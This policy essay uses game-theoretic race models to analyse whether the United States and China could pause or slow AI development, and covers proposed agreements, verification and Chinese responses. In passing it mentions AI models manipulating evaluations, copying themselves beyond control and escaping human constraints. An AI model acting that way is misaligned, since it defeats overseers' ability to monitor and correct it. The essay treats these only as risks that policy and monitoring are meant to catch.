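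Models of this kind go back to "Racing to the precipice" (2016), in which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman showed how competitors skimp on safety to get ahead. Roussel and colleagues change one of its assumptions by letting the loss from an uncontrolled AI exceed the gain from winning.

### Four parameters and four outcomes

Each state in the model chooses once, either to race or to pause. A racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, which ruins both sides, but there is no such risk if a pausing state wins. Because a pausing state can still win, pausing in this model is closer to pacing than to a complete halt.

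The best choice depends on four quantities:

- Δ, the capability gap, is how far the leader is ahead of the laggard.
- W, the winner's advantage, runs from 0, where the loser of a safe race does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- C is the cost of losing control, in multiples of the value of winning safely.
- σ is the uncertainty about the technology. The larger it is, the less a given gap tells anyone about who will win.

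In Roussel and colleagues' formulas, σ measures how much luck affects who wins the race. They describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but the formulas assume that one side always wins.

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). A state that races while the other pauses gains 0.15 on it, so for a leader that pauses alone, Δ − 0.15 replaces Δ. This is the same subtraction as taking an accepted delay away from a lead in months. The expected payoff for state i, facing state j, is

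P(i wins)·[s_i − (1 − s_i)·C] + P(i loses)·[s_j·(1 − W) − (1 − s_j)·C]

where s is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W, and a catastrophe −C.

Four situations can result:

- In Safe Harmony, both states pause, because each thinks that losing control would cost too much for racing to be worthwhile.
- In Preemption, both race, because each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe. This is most likely when they are nearly level.
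- In Trust, both prefer a shared pause to a shared race, but neither wants to be the only one pausing.
- In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races, because the laggard sees a small chance of overtaking.

Roussel and colleagues work out the boundaries between these situations, and their formula also gives the payoffs for any case. In both examples below, the winner takes everything (W = 1) and σ is 0.1. The Trust example has a gap of 0.1 and a catastrophe whose harm is 3.5 times the value of winning. The Subversion example has a gap of 0.25 and a catastrophe whose harm is twice that value.

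| | Trust: leader | Trust: laggard | Subversion: leader | Subversion: laggard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Only the laggard races | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Only the leader races | 0.30 | −0.41 | 0.54 | −0.28 |
| Both race | 0.10 | −0.30 | 0.49 | −0.24 |

Restraint by the leader can succeed in the Trust example because, once the laggard sees that the leader has paused, it gets 0.27 by pausing too and only 0.20 by racing. The leader also risks little by pausing first. Pausing leaves it 0.05 worse off if the laggard races anyway, but 0.43 better off if the laggard pauses too, so the leader should pause if it thinks the laggard is more than about 10% likely to do the same. The laggard risks much more by pausing alone and needs to be over 60% confident that the leader will pause. A leader in this position should therefore make its restraint easy to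 check.

In the Subversion example, when the leader pauses, the laggard gets 0.15 by racing and 0.08 by pausing, so the leader's pause does not lead it to pause too. Pausing is still the leader's best choice, since it gets 0.65 by pausing and 0.49 by racing. It can give up 0.15 of its 0.25 lead and remain ahead. The laggard then wins only 27% of the time, and the chance of catastrophe is about 4%, compared with 15% if both race.

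Bessent's inference that America can't pause because China won't is therefore correct for the payoffs in the Trust example but wrong for those in the Subversion example. The answer depends mostly on whether the pause would set America back by more than its lead. On the middle estimate of that lead, a 60–90-day waiting period would set America back by less, as in the Subversion example, but a one-year slowdown would not.

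### Ways out of Subversion

Sinha's column in The New Indian Express calls Amodei's essay "a Subversion document" because the essay assumes that the laggard will keep going and proposes export controls to stop it from overtaking the leader. Sinha objects that in the model, Subversion ends when the laggard comes to see catastrophe as worse than it did before, and that cutting the laggard's chip supply doesn't end it.

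He is right about the laggard's choice. In the example, the laggard would start to match the leader's pause if C rose from 2 to about 3.8. Taking away its chips would widen the gap between them and slightly raise that threshold, but it would also make the laggard's racing less dangerous. If Δ grew from 0.25 to 0.4, the laggard's chance of beating a paused leader would fall from 27% to under 8%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 4% to about 1%. Amodei's controls could therefore achieve much of what he wants even if they don't persuade the Chinese government to pause.

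Sharing the gains would directly change the laggard's incentives. If the loser of a safe race could count on 40% of what the winner gets (W = 0.6), the laggard in the example would do slightly better by pausing. But the laggard would have to believe the promise, and it may be hard to make a state keep its promise after it has won a race for superintelligence.

### What the model assumes

The 15% risk is a judgement based on surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers put the chance of a disaster on this scale at 10% or more. The model also gives both states the same C, although each would act on its own estimate. Roussel and colleagues argue that people increasingly see losing control as harmful, and they cite open letters, American polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit in Britain and the safety institutes that followed it. Most of this evidence is Western, and in Subversion the laggard's opinion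 is the one that has to change. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, a plain-language summary from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, they treat whether the conditions for a self-interested pause exist today as a separate question.

The model may also be too pessimistic because it assumes that the laggard's speed doesn't depend on the leader's. ChinaTalk compares Chinese companies to a cyclist riding in a leader's slipstream, which implies that they would slow down if the leader did. Suppose that half of any American slowdown passed on to China, so that a racing laggard gained 0.075 on a paused leader instead of 0.15. The leader in the Trust example would then get about 0.33 by pausing against a racing laggard, compared with 0.10 by racing. It would pause whatever it expected the laggard to do, and the laggard's best reply would be to pause too, so the problem of trust would disappear. How much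 of a slowdown really passes on is an empirical question.

### From a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma

The usual argument for racing treats the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, start with this game and revise its payoffs in three steps. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that at least matches people in every cognitive field.) The table gives the payoffs for one of two identical states.

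| | Usual case for racing | After counting the risks of a race | After doubting the prize | After adding the benefits of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Only this state races | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the other races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The value of a shared race falls from 2 to 1 because a race makes several disasters more likely, including preventive war and nuclear escalation, and aligning the AI would prevent only some of them. Racing also undermines safety research, because learning from a test that a model is dangerous is of little use to a developer that can't risk falling behind by stopping.

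The value of racing alone falls from 4 to 3 because the winner may not be able to dominate anyone. Dominance might require a very large lead, and the loser could narrow the gap by stealing the model or sabotaging the data centre. Agreements on testing, verification and shared safety research raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5.

The result is a trust dilemma, in which each side's best reply is to do what its rival does, whether that is holding back or racing. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, reaches the same conclusion. In its example, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. It also thinks that if it refrains, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers as bad as losing control. Building is then the smaller risk, but refraining would become the smaller one if anything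 cut the chance of Chinese development below 10%.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ranked the outcomes using their own judgement, and they ask readers to consider only that ranking, not the exact numbers. Someone who thinks that winning brings complete domination would restore the payoff of 4 for winning. If that person also valued cooperation at only 3, the game would again be a prisoner's dilemma. The states in their matrix are also identical, so it cannot represent a leader that could slow down and stay ahead.

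They take no position on whether a state should race if it is certain that its opponent will race regardless, because they consider such certainty unrealistic. Bessent claims exactly that certainty. Their best reply to him is that racing makes the other side more likely to race, so an American policy based on his forecast could help make it true. Writing in 2025, they doubted that China was in a race to AGI.

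### When cheating pays

These models address whether states would choose restraint. In *Part III* of a report on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) ask whether an agreement would survive once both sides had joined. The guarantees would rely on an extra processor attached to each AI chip that can prove what the chip has been doing or stop it from breaking agreed rules.

They set the value of keeping the agreement at 1 and the value of losing the race, or of a catastrophe, at 0. Let U be the value of winning the race, d the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and p the chance that the first side to cheat goes on to win. Cheating doesn't pay if

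U·(1 − d)·p < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, the agreement is stable as long as the cheat's chance of winning stays below 74%. If the other side detects cheating quickly, this chance stays near 50%. But if winning is worth 2, the limit falls to 56%, which leaves little room for slow detection. When U is 1.5 and d is above one-third, cheating doesn't pay even for a state that is sure to win. (Aarne and Petrie give the general limit for d as 1/U, but their inequality implies 1 − 1/U.)

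The same calculation applies to a leader deciding whether to join. Aarne and Petrie think a state with an 80% chance of winning might still sign. If winning is worth 1.5, it would sign only if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17%, so in their example, where the risk is 10%, it would stay out. The laggard could then offer concessions to make the agreement more valuable to the leader.

All these figures depend on treating defeat as no better than catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. If so, states have less reason to fear a race and more reason to cheat than the model implies.

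### Why a threat to resume may not be believed

In Roussel and colleagues' model, the states choose only once, so neither can react to the other. *To regulate or not* (2019) examined a race with repeated rounds, in which some players start by taking precautions and then copy their opponent's last move. A government can follow the same strategy by promising restraint that ends if the rival refuses to join or breaks its word.

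The offer changes the laggard's calculation in the Subversion example. Racing is worth 0.15 to the laggard if the leader stays paused and −0.24 if the leader resumes racing, while pausing is worth 0.08. The laggard should therefore pause if it sees at least a one-in-five chance that the leader will resume.

The leader would not want to carry out its threat, because once the laggard is racing, the leader gets 0.65 by staying paused and 0.49 by resuming. A laggard that knows this may ignore the threat. The leader can make the threat more believable by passing a law under which the restraint expires unless legislators renew it. With the example's payoffs, such a law is worthwhile if it has at least a 38% chance of persuading the laggard to pause. If the laggard races anyway, the leader has committed itself to a race it would have preferred to avoid.

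For a conditional commitment to work, Washington has to convince Beijing both that it will resume development if China refuses and that it will keep holding back if China complies. Most of the American debate concerns only the first promise, but real governments may find the second harder to make credible. Beijing would easily believe that an administration that regards a slowdown as a mistake would resume development. It might doubt that Washington would keep holding back after China had complied.

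For opponents who worry about the lead, the main attraction of a lapse clause is that it limits how much of the lead an early stage can use up. An open-ended slowdown could use up all of it, but one that lapses if a rival refuses should use up only what is lost before it ends.

### How quickly restraint has to end

To work, a conditional commitment needs a trigger, a way to detect that the trigger has been met, a response that takes effect before the lead is gone, and a right to withdraw. The timing can be written as

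remaining lead = initial lead − r × (time to detect + time to decide + time to restart)

where r is the share of normal progress that the leader gives up, so 1 means a full pause and 0.5 means half speed. The formula assumes that the rival keeps to its usual speed.

Slow detection is much more dangerous for a full pause than for pacing. Suppose a country with a lead of six and a half months needs three months to detect that its rival is racing, one to decide what to do and two to get its companies back to full speed. If it had been pacing them at half speed, it would lose three months and still be three and a half ahead. After a full pause, it would be half a month ahead. If detection took nine months, half speed would leave it half a month ahead, and a full pause would leave it five and a half months behind.

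A breach is fairly clear once someone has found it, but refusal is harder to define because a government that wants to gain time can keep negotiating without ever saying no. A commitment that lapses on refusal therefore needs a deadline for the rival to do something observable, such as admit inspectors. It should also specify what ends the restraint if everyone complies. In Astral Codex Ten's satirical dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, the supporter of a pause suggests that the two countries agree on a red line that would start the pause and green lines that would end it. The green lines would be the control methods the countries need to see. Without them, either side might reasonably suspect that a supposedly temporary pause was permanent.

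Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the security consultancy Gladstone AI, expects that a deadly AI accident could bring Trump and Xi to negotiate directly. But in an October 2026 interview, Shapira's *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, he says that no technology today can confirm with confidence that China had stopped. Partial methods can still catch large violations. Aarne and Petrie suggest dismantling and testing one in every thousand finished chips. If a manufacturer had tampered with 1,000 chips, inspectors would have a 63% chance of examining at least one. With 100 altered chips, the chance falls to about 10%, so this check would do little against someone who needs only a few altered chips.

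Checks can also reveal too much about a rival's progress. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, knowing more about that progress can increase the danger, and Roussel and colleagues expect that a pause would be easier to sustain if rivals were unsure how large the gap between them was. A state that learns it has nearly the same capabilities as its rival may be tempted to speed up its development. Inspectors should therefore report whether each side is keeping the rules, and reveal as little as possible about how capable its models are.

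A company that pauses development may be unable to resume quickly if its researchers have left, it has rented its compute to others, or it has cancelled a data centre that would take years to build. Any large model it did not start training during the pause would also take months to train. A waiting period before a company uses a new model for research is much easier to reverse, because the model already exists and staff can start using it the day the rule lapses. Governments that want restraint that lapses if a rival refuses should therefore prefer measures that leave a company's staff and compute in place.

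Being ready to restart has its own danger, which Aarne and Petrie call a compute overhang. Under an agreement that relies on verification alone, both sides keep large numbers of unrestricted chips. If the agreement collapses, they can use all of them for the forbidden work at once, and the race that follows may be faster than the one they had stopped. Chips that physically enforce the rules avoid this, but a state that secretly found a way around the restrictions would gain a bigger advantage, because its rival's chips would still be bound by them.

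A short notice period for withdrawal protects a state from being overtaken, but it also lets either side leave over a rumour. If a mistaken report of a secret training run led the United States to resume, China would see an American breach and resume as well. Restoring speed in stages would give the accused side time to answer. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a state caught in a violation could accept more intrusive inspections for a while to rebuild confidence. A gradual response uses up more of the lead than an immediate restart, so a country with only three months to spare could wait far less time than one with nine.

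### The AI Futures Project: pause, negotiate and perhaps resume

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree on a slowdown that each can verify. Thomas Larsen, a member of the group, says in Axios' *First look* (2026) that development would take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". In their introduction to an interview with the group's founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox explain that superintelligence arrives in the scenario in 2040, after years of work on alignment and on spreading power widely. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal in which joint regulation means neither country has to worry that the other will cut corners.

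According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the scenario assumes that America makes only good choices, while other countries behave naturally and try to thwart America when that serves them. The scenario can therefore show what a well-run policy might achieve, but it is little help in judging how much incompetence the policy would survive.

Lifland explains that, under the group's approach, the United States would spend the early pause he favours trying very hard to negotiate Plan A or a stricter international halt. "If, and only if" the talks failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would switch to Plan B. American companies would then resume as slowly as they could without losing to China, while their government tried to slow China down.

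Plan B gives advocates of a pause an answer to critics who say they have no plan for a refusal. Its weak point is the period before it begins. During a full pause, each month of talks uses up a month of the US lead unless China slows too. With a lead of six and a half months and two months needed to restart, Washington would have to give up on the talks after about four months, which is very little time to negotiate an arms control deal. Starting Plan B also depends on a judgement about Chinese intentions, which Beijing could keep ambiguous. Developing AI at half speed during the talks, instead of pausing, would double the available time but send a weaker signal than Lifland wants.

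To move "as slowly as possible without losing," American officials also need to know roughly how fast China is moving. Monitoring Chinese compute is therefore as necessary for Plan B, which begins when an agreement has failed, as it is for Plan A.

Some campaigners want a pause without any such fallback. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, calls their position SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". According to Mowshowitz's *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander favours a global pause but thinks it will probably not happen, and he fears that some ways of campaigning for one would leave the world worse prepared if the race continues. He would rather keep safety-minded people inside the companies. Mowshowitz replies that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop.

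Alexander's worry applies less to restraint that lapses if the rival refuses, because such restraint includes a plan for what to do if the race continues. Mowshowitz's argument is moral and doesn't depend on what the rival does. The Subversion example shows that even self-interest alone sometimes favours stopping unconditionally, but only for a leader that can bear the consequences.

### MIRI's draft agreement: making it hard to leave

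The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, believes superintelligence built with present methods would probably cause human extinction, and it wants much tighter limits. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted an international agreement for MIRI. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict large training runs and dangerous research but leave today's safe applications available. Lifland would accept this deal, among others, in place of Plan A.

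In a post about countries that stay out, MIRI describes a phased introduction that begins with transparency and confidence-building, then develops verification, and gradually adds binding commitments. Members would gather their advanced chips into monitored clusters and accept inspections within 24 hours if there was a credible concern. Outsiders would lose access to new chips and chipmaking equipment, and members could not fund, teach or otherwise assist banned research anywhere in the world. Poorer countries that joined would get technical help, and members could use the coalition's compute for beneficial purposes.

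Any state that moved credibly towards superintelligence, whether or not it had signed, would face escalating measures, from sanctions to cyber operations to the seizure or disabling of its hardware. A member could withdraw, but it would first have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its chip clusters, and it would remain subject to the same measures afterwards.

These terms are almost the opposite of a lapse clause, because MIRI's draft protects everyone by making it very hard for anybody to start again, whereas Plan B lets the United States do so for its own protection. The 12-month exit reassures a state that fears a sudden breakout but alarms one that fears being trapped while a rival cheats. A government would need great confidence in the inspections before accepting such a rule.

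MIRI's claim that "Partial adoption is not a deal-breaker" doesn't answer Bessent, because it applies to a coalition that already includes the United States and China and controls nearly all advanced chips. A small country outside that coalition would find it extremely difficult to build frontier models. If China stayed outside, the same controls would slow it but not stop it, because it already has a large stock of chips and its own chipmakers. MIRI also thinks a halt by the leading country alone would most likely be insufficient.

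Threatening a nuclear power's data centres is also very different from threatening a small country's. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss a similar proposal in which rivals deter each other by threatening to sabotage dangerous projects. They warn that if better security made cyberattacks ineffective, rivals would have to threaten missile strikes instead, and a state might strike a data centre because it was wrong about what was inside. They also note that better algorithms and hardware would eventually let developers do without large data centres. MIRI accepts that progress outside the coalition could erode its advantage, though it thinks a country with little compute would need many years to make that progress.

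### Wagman's brakes

Shlomit Wagman (2026) proposes a narrower bargain in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*. She is a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School and formerly led Israel's anti-money-laundering authority and a risk group at the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering. She thinks Washington and Beijing will not soon agree on privacy, censorship or military AI, but that both would lose if an AI copied itself beyond anyone's control or helped someone make a biological weapon.

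They would agree in advance on early warning signs rather than set a permanent speed limit. Wagman's examples include rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate evaluations, and unusual increases in compute use. If the signs showed that a dangerous capability was approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, specified kinds of development would slow or stop. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* had proposed related thresholds that give warning before a model crosses a red line. Developers would answer to their own national authorities.

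Agreeing beforehand on how to slow AI development shortens a decision that could otherwise take months in a crisis. It also requires no sacrifice until there is evidence of danger, so the leader would give up little of its lead before then. However, some signs of danger are much easier for outsiders to observe than others. Satellites and chip records might reveal a jump in compute, but only someone inside a company could measure how much of its research was being done by AI. A developer close to the threshold would also have a strong reason to report a lower figure.

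Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible, and that evaluators inside companies do not solve the problem of verification between states. She aims to make cheating detectable enough, and penalised heavily enough, that complying is the rational choice. In Aarne and Petrie's inequality, faster detection lowers p, a cheating state's chance of winning, and penalties lower U, the value of winning. *The Manhattan Trap* is sceptical about penalties, arguing that no realistic commitment can change the relative payoffs when a state believes its survival is at stake. If that is right, compliance depends mainly on early detection, and on each side believing that an uncontrolled AI would threaten its own survival too.

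The two governments would have to sign Wagman's pact together, but the United States could adopt the same warning signs for its own companies first. It could attach a brake that would release after a fixed period if China had not adopted a matching one. This would let the United States test the measurements on real companies before asking China to rely on them.

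## Whether early steps help or hinder an agreement with China

If the United States adopted Wagman's warning signs on its own, China might find a later pact easier to join because the United States would already have shown that the measurements work. But China might also distrust rules that Americans had written to suit themselves. In the test for early stages, the net effect is q1 minus q0, where q1 is the chance of a deal with the early stage and q0 is the chance without it.

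### Building blocks and stumbling blocks

Trade economists have argued about a similar problem since the early 1990s, when Jagdish Bhagwati asked whether regional trade agreements were "building blocks" or "stumbling blocks" for worldwide free trade. Richard Baldwin's "domino theory" suggests they are building blocks. When some countries drop tariffs among themselves, exporters outside the group lose sales and press their own governments to join, and every new member makes staying out more expensive. But Philip Levy showed in 1997 that a two-country agreement can lead voters to reject a worldwide deal they would otherwise have accepted, if the agreement gives a majority of them more than worldwide free trade would.

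Evidence from trade agreements is mixed. Nuno Limão (2006) found that in the global trade talks of 1986–94, the United States cut tariffs less on goods it already imported under preferential agreements than on similar goods it did not. Antoni Estevadeordal, Caroline Freund and Emanuel Ornelas (2008) found that Latin American countries that lowered tariffs for their neighbours tended to lower them for outsiders too, except in customs unions, where members share one external tariff. The design of a regional agreement therefore seems to matter more than its being regional. By loose analogy, an AI coalition that agrees on how to test models leaves each member free to deal with China, but one built around shared export controls does not.

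Both mechanisms could work in AI. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, suggests that cloud providers and sites like Hugging Face should host foreign open models only if the models pass American safety tests. Chinese developers would then have to pass the tests to keep their American users. Those users are valuable, since Chinese open models account for over a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. MacCarthy thinks China might copy the testing system or rely on the American one.

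But MacCarthy also fears that Washington may ban Chinese models to protect American companies from competition. Those companies would then profit from China's exclusion and have a reason to lobby against any deal that ended it.

Partial success might also weaken the pressure for a wider agreement, because legislators lose interest in a danger that seems to be under control. This effect is real, but it is a strange reason to decline an early stage, because the pressure would have come from accidents that the early stage prevented. Preventing those accidents is part of the early stage's standalone value.

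### Tested inspections and visible restraint

Anyone who negotiates an inspection has to settle what the inspectors may see, whom they may question and who controls their report. Apollo and OpenAI were still arguing about the scope of their agreement weeks after announcing it. It is much better for two American organisations to have that argument in 2026 than for the United States and China to have it during a crisis. Definitions may also carry over. In the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, the analyst Paul Triolo predicts that the two governments will try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model. An American law with a waiting period would have to define a "significantly more capable" model, and negotiators could start from that definition.

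METR works at Anthropic with the company's consent, and a Chinese ministry is unlikely to give METR similar access. Tested methods remove a technical obstacle to a deal, so they make one more likely only if both governments already want it.

Early restraint might help create that wish by showing that Americans will accept limits themselves. Chinese commentators doubt that they will. The telecom analyst Ma Jihua told the state-backed newspaper Global Times that "no company will actually slow down" (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). Two days later, the newspaper's *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) pointed out that the companies calling for a slowdown were adding computing power, building new models and preparing to sell shares.

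A sceptic like Ma will be convinced only by a step that demands more sacrifice than an insincere company would accept. Anthropic's steps in November hardly meet that standard, because Lifland estimates that they delay dangerous capabilities very little. A 60–90-day waiting period for every American developer would be much harder to dismiss, but it would also use up months of the American lead. Measures that preserve the lead therefore tend to be weak evidence of sincerity.

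### A demanding club that admits others later

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made the best-known theoretical case for starting small in "Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism" (1998). They compared two ways to build an international agreement: inviting every relevant country at the start, or beginning with the countries that want the most cooperation and admitting the rest as they become willing to accept the terms. In their model, countries differ in how much cooperation they want, and all members must observe the same level. Under these assumptions, starting small leads to deeper cooperation because reluctant countries have no say when the founders write the rules.

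As a simplified example, suppose that five countries would ideally set limits on AI of 9, 8, 4, 3 and 2 on a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 is the strictest. If all five found the agreement and decide by majority, they settle on 4, because three of them oppose anything stricter. If the two keenest begin alone, they can agree on 8 and require four votes out of five for any later change. When the other three join, they would prefer a looser limit but have only three of the four votes they need to change it. The agreement ends up with the same five members, but with a limit of 8 instead of 4.

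A country that wants a limit of 4 would join a club with a stricter limit of 8 only if its views had changed or membership brought benefits that made up for the stricter rule. A trade bloc can offer access to its market, and an AI coalition could offer incident warnings, compute and access to models. But the United States is deliberately keeping its best chips from China.

China can also start its own clubs, while a small country might accept a demanding club's terms because it has no alternative. Asia Times reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* adds that a new intergovernmental body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, followed later that month. The model is therefore a better guide to how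 democracies might recruit South Korea or Brazil than to how they might recruit China.

It also recommends strict rules from the start, but the democracies have not written any. The Paris Call, for example, asks for outside testing "where appropriate". A club with such loose terms excludes China without getting the stricter rules that might justify leaving China out.

Michael Gilligan (2004) questioned the assumption that all members of an agreement must take on the same obligations. In his model, obligations can differ, and an agreement can add members without becoming shallower. This suggests that democracies could hold one another to strict rules while signing a much looser agreement with China, such as the ban on AI help with biological weapons at the bottom of Amodei's four levels. They would not have to finish their own rules first.

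### Restraint that nobody paid for

Early restraint may also weaken a later agreement by giving away something the other side would have made concessions to get. In "Global Environmental Problems" (1991), the economist Michael Hoel considered two countries that share a pollution problem, one of which cuts its emissions by more than its own interest requires. He showed that without a treaty, the other country responds by polluting more, which undoes part of the cut. If the two then negotiate a treaty, the country that cut early gets worse terms, and total pollution may be higher than it would have been without the early cut.

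Each side in a negotiation compares an offer with what it would get if the talks failed. A country whose neighbour will cut emissions anyway loses little by refusing, so it can demand more before it signs.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that China gains 2 from each unit of American restraint and loses 3 from each unit of its own, and that the United States can give at most 6 units. If the United States offers all 6, China gains 12 and would give up to 4 units in return, for a maximum total of 10 units of restraint between them. If the United States has already given 3 units unconditionally, it has only 3 left to offer. China gains 6 from those and would give at most 2 units in return, so the maximum total, including the 3 already given, falls to 8.

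If the talks fail, though, the country that acted early still has its 3 units of restraint, while the country that waited has none. With a probability p of a deal, waiting produces 10p units on average and acting early produces 8p + 3(1 − p), so acting early produces more restraint on average when p is below 60%. Someone who expects China to refuse therefore can't use Hoel's result as a reason to wait. Almost nobody in this debate puts the chance of a deal on slowing AI above 60%.

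The result also requires that China value what the United States gives away. President Trump apparently thinks China values an American slowdown. According to Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*, he told reporters in September that the Chinese wanted to halt American progress because the United States was so far ahead. China has much less reason to make concessions in return for METR's desks at Anthropic, so Washington could not have traded them to Beijing and loses nothing by having them now. A slowdown that ends if China refuses a deal also avoids most of the problem, because China cannot count on it continuing without one.

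The United States has already made a free concession to China, though on chips rather than safety. In October 2025, Trump obtained a trade truce from Xi without offering advanced chips. Six weeks later he allowed their sale anyway and seems to have received nothing in return, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

### What the Chinese press objected to

The phrase "Cold War playbook", which Alberto attributes to Xi Jinping, appeared in a Global Times editorial two days after Amodei's September essay. The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026) reports that the newspaper accused Amodei of really trying to hold back Chinese AI, preserve American dominance and shut China out of global AI governance. The editorial also warned that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI, which is close to Western treaty advocates' weakest-link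 argument.

La Opinión's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE.UU* (2026) reports more of the editorial, which accuses Amodei of wanting to "strangle" Chinese AI, widen the gap, and only then negotiate a slowdown. The editorial cites his proposals on chip exports, distillation and the theft of models as evidence. Its summary of his position is hostile, but not false.

All three measures come from the half of Amodei's plan meant to keep China behind, and embedded evaluators are not among them. If the editorial reflects what Chinese officials object to, the early stages look like containment largely because Amodei presented them together with export controls. Congress could require evaluators without mentioning China.

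China Daily, the Communist Party's main English-language newspaper, objected to the coalition itself. It compared the agreement among Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. The comparison fairly describes the strategy that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom recommend, and shows how that strategy may look to a country outside the coalition. But in the same article, China Daily endorsed the planned safety dialogue and said that the two countries should cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone".

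Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun similarly warned against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and called for open and inclusive development. State newspapers write partly for foreign readers and partly to strengthen China's position before talks, so their angry tone is weak evidence of what Beijing would refuse in private. Their complaints about chips are probably more sincere. After the May summit in Beijing, CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* judged that the Chinese government was trying to gain time and prevent new tariffs and export controls.

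Amodei cites the American–Soviet arms talks as a model. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* recounts a conversation in Beijing in which its writer raised the same precedent and a counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." Chinese officials may associate the talks with the Soviet Union's collapse, whereas an American audience remembers them as a way to survive the Cold War.

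### What Chinese policymakers fear

In *China is scared of AI* (2026), the analyst Kyle Chan explains why Chinese officials saw little reason in September to slow down. Chinese companies also work on recursive self-improvement, but they have less compute and progress more slowly, so they think any loss of control is still far away. Policymakers seem to agree. They worry more about deepfakes of political leaders, chatbots that say the wrong thing about Taiwan, children who become dependent on AI companions, and unrest that could threaten the Communist Party. China already requires developers to register most new public models and put them through tests before release, mainly to control these risks.

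Chinese officials have begun to worry about two of the dangers that worry Americans, hacking and loss of control over AI. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April, the head of China's main security agency warned that critical infrastructure was now vulnerable to attacks by AI. An American security company then built an experimental tool that could quickly take over accounts on WeChat, which has 1.4 billion monthly users. Xi mentioned loss of control in July, and a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, later warned of "extreme loss of control" and cited the American break-outs.

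In November, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, went further. Its essay "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?" said that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. As recently as September, Chan wrote that fear of extinction was not central to Chinese policymaking. One essay doesn't commit the government to anything, but the party now seems at least willing to let officials discuss that fear.

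In the race models, a trailing country has more reason to hold back when it thinks a catastrophe would be worse. Much of the evidence of danger that Chinese officials cite comes from American incidents. Early stages that require American companies to disclose such incidents would give Beijing more of this evidence, and that may be the most promising way for these stages to raise the chance of a deal. Export controls may have the opposite effect. If Chinese developers think the danger is distant because their own progress is slow, restricting their chips further could prolong that belief.

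Fear of AI can also make agreement harder. The Chinese security chief named models from OpenAI and Anthropic as sources of the threat, and a government that fears an American cyberweapon may decide to build its own. Chan thinks the two countries should first acknowledge how each sees the risks, then look for dangers both want to avoid, such as a terrorist with a virus or an AI that escapes by accident. Disclosing an accident would probably help more with this than demonstrating what American models can attack.

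### What the September summit produced

Trump and Xi met in Washington on 24 September, twelve days after Amodei's essay. The official American account is The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), a fact sheet whose contents Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints. It has three items on AI:

- The two countries established a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November 2026.
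- They agreed to set up "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".
- The two leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

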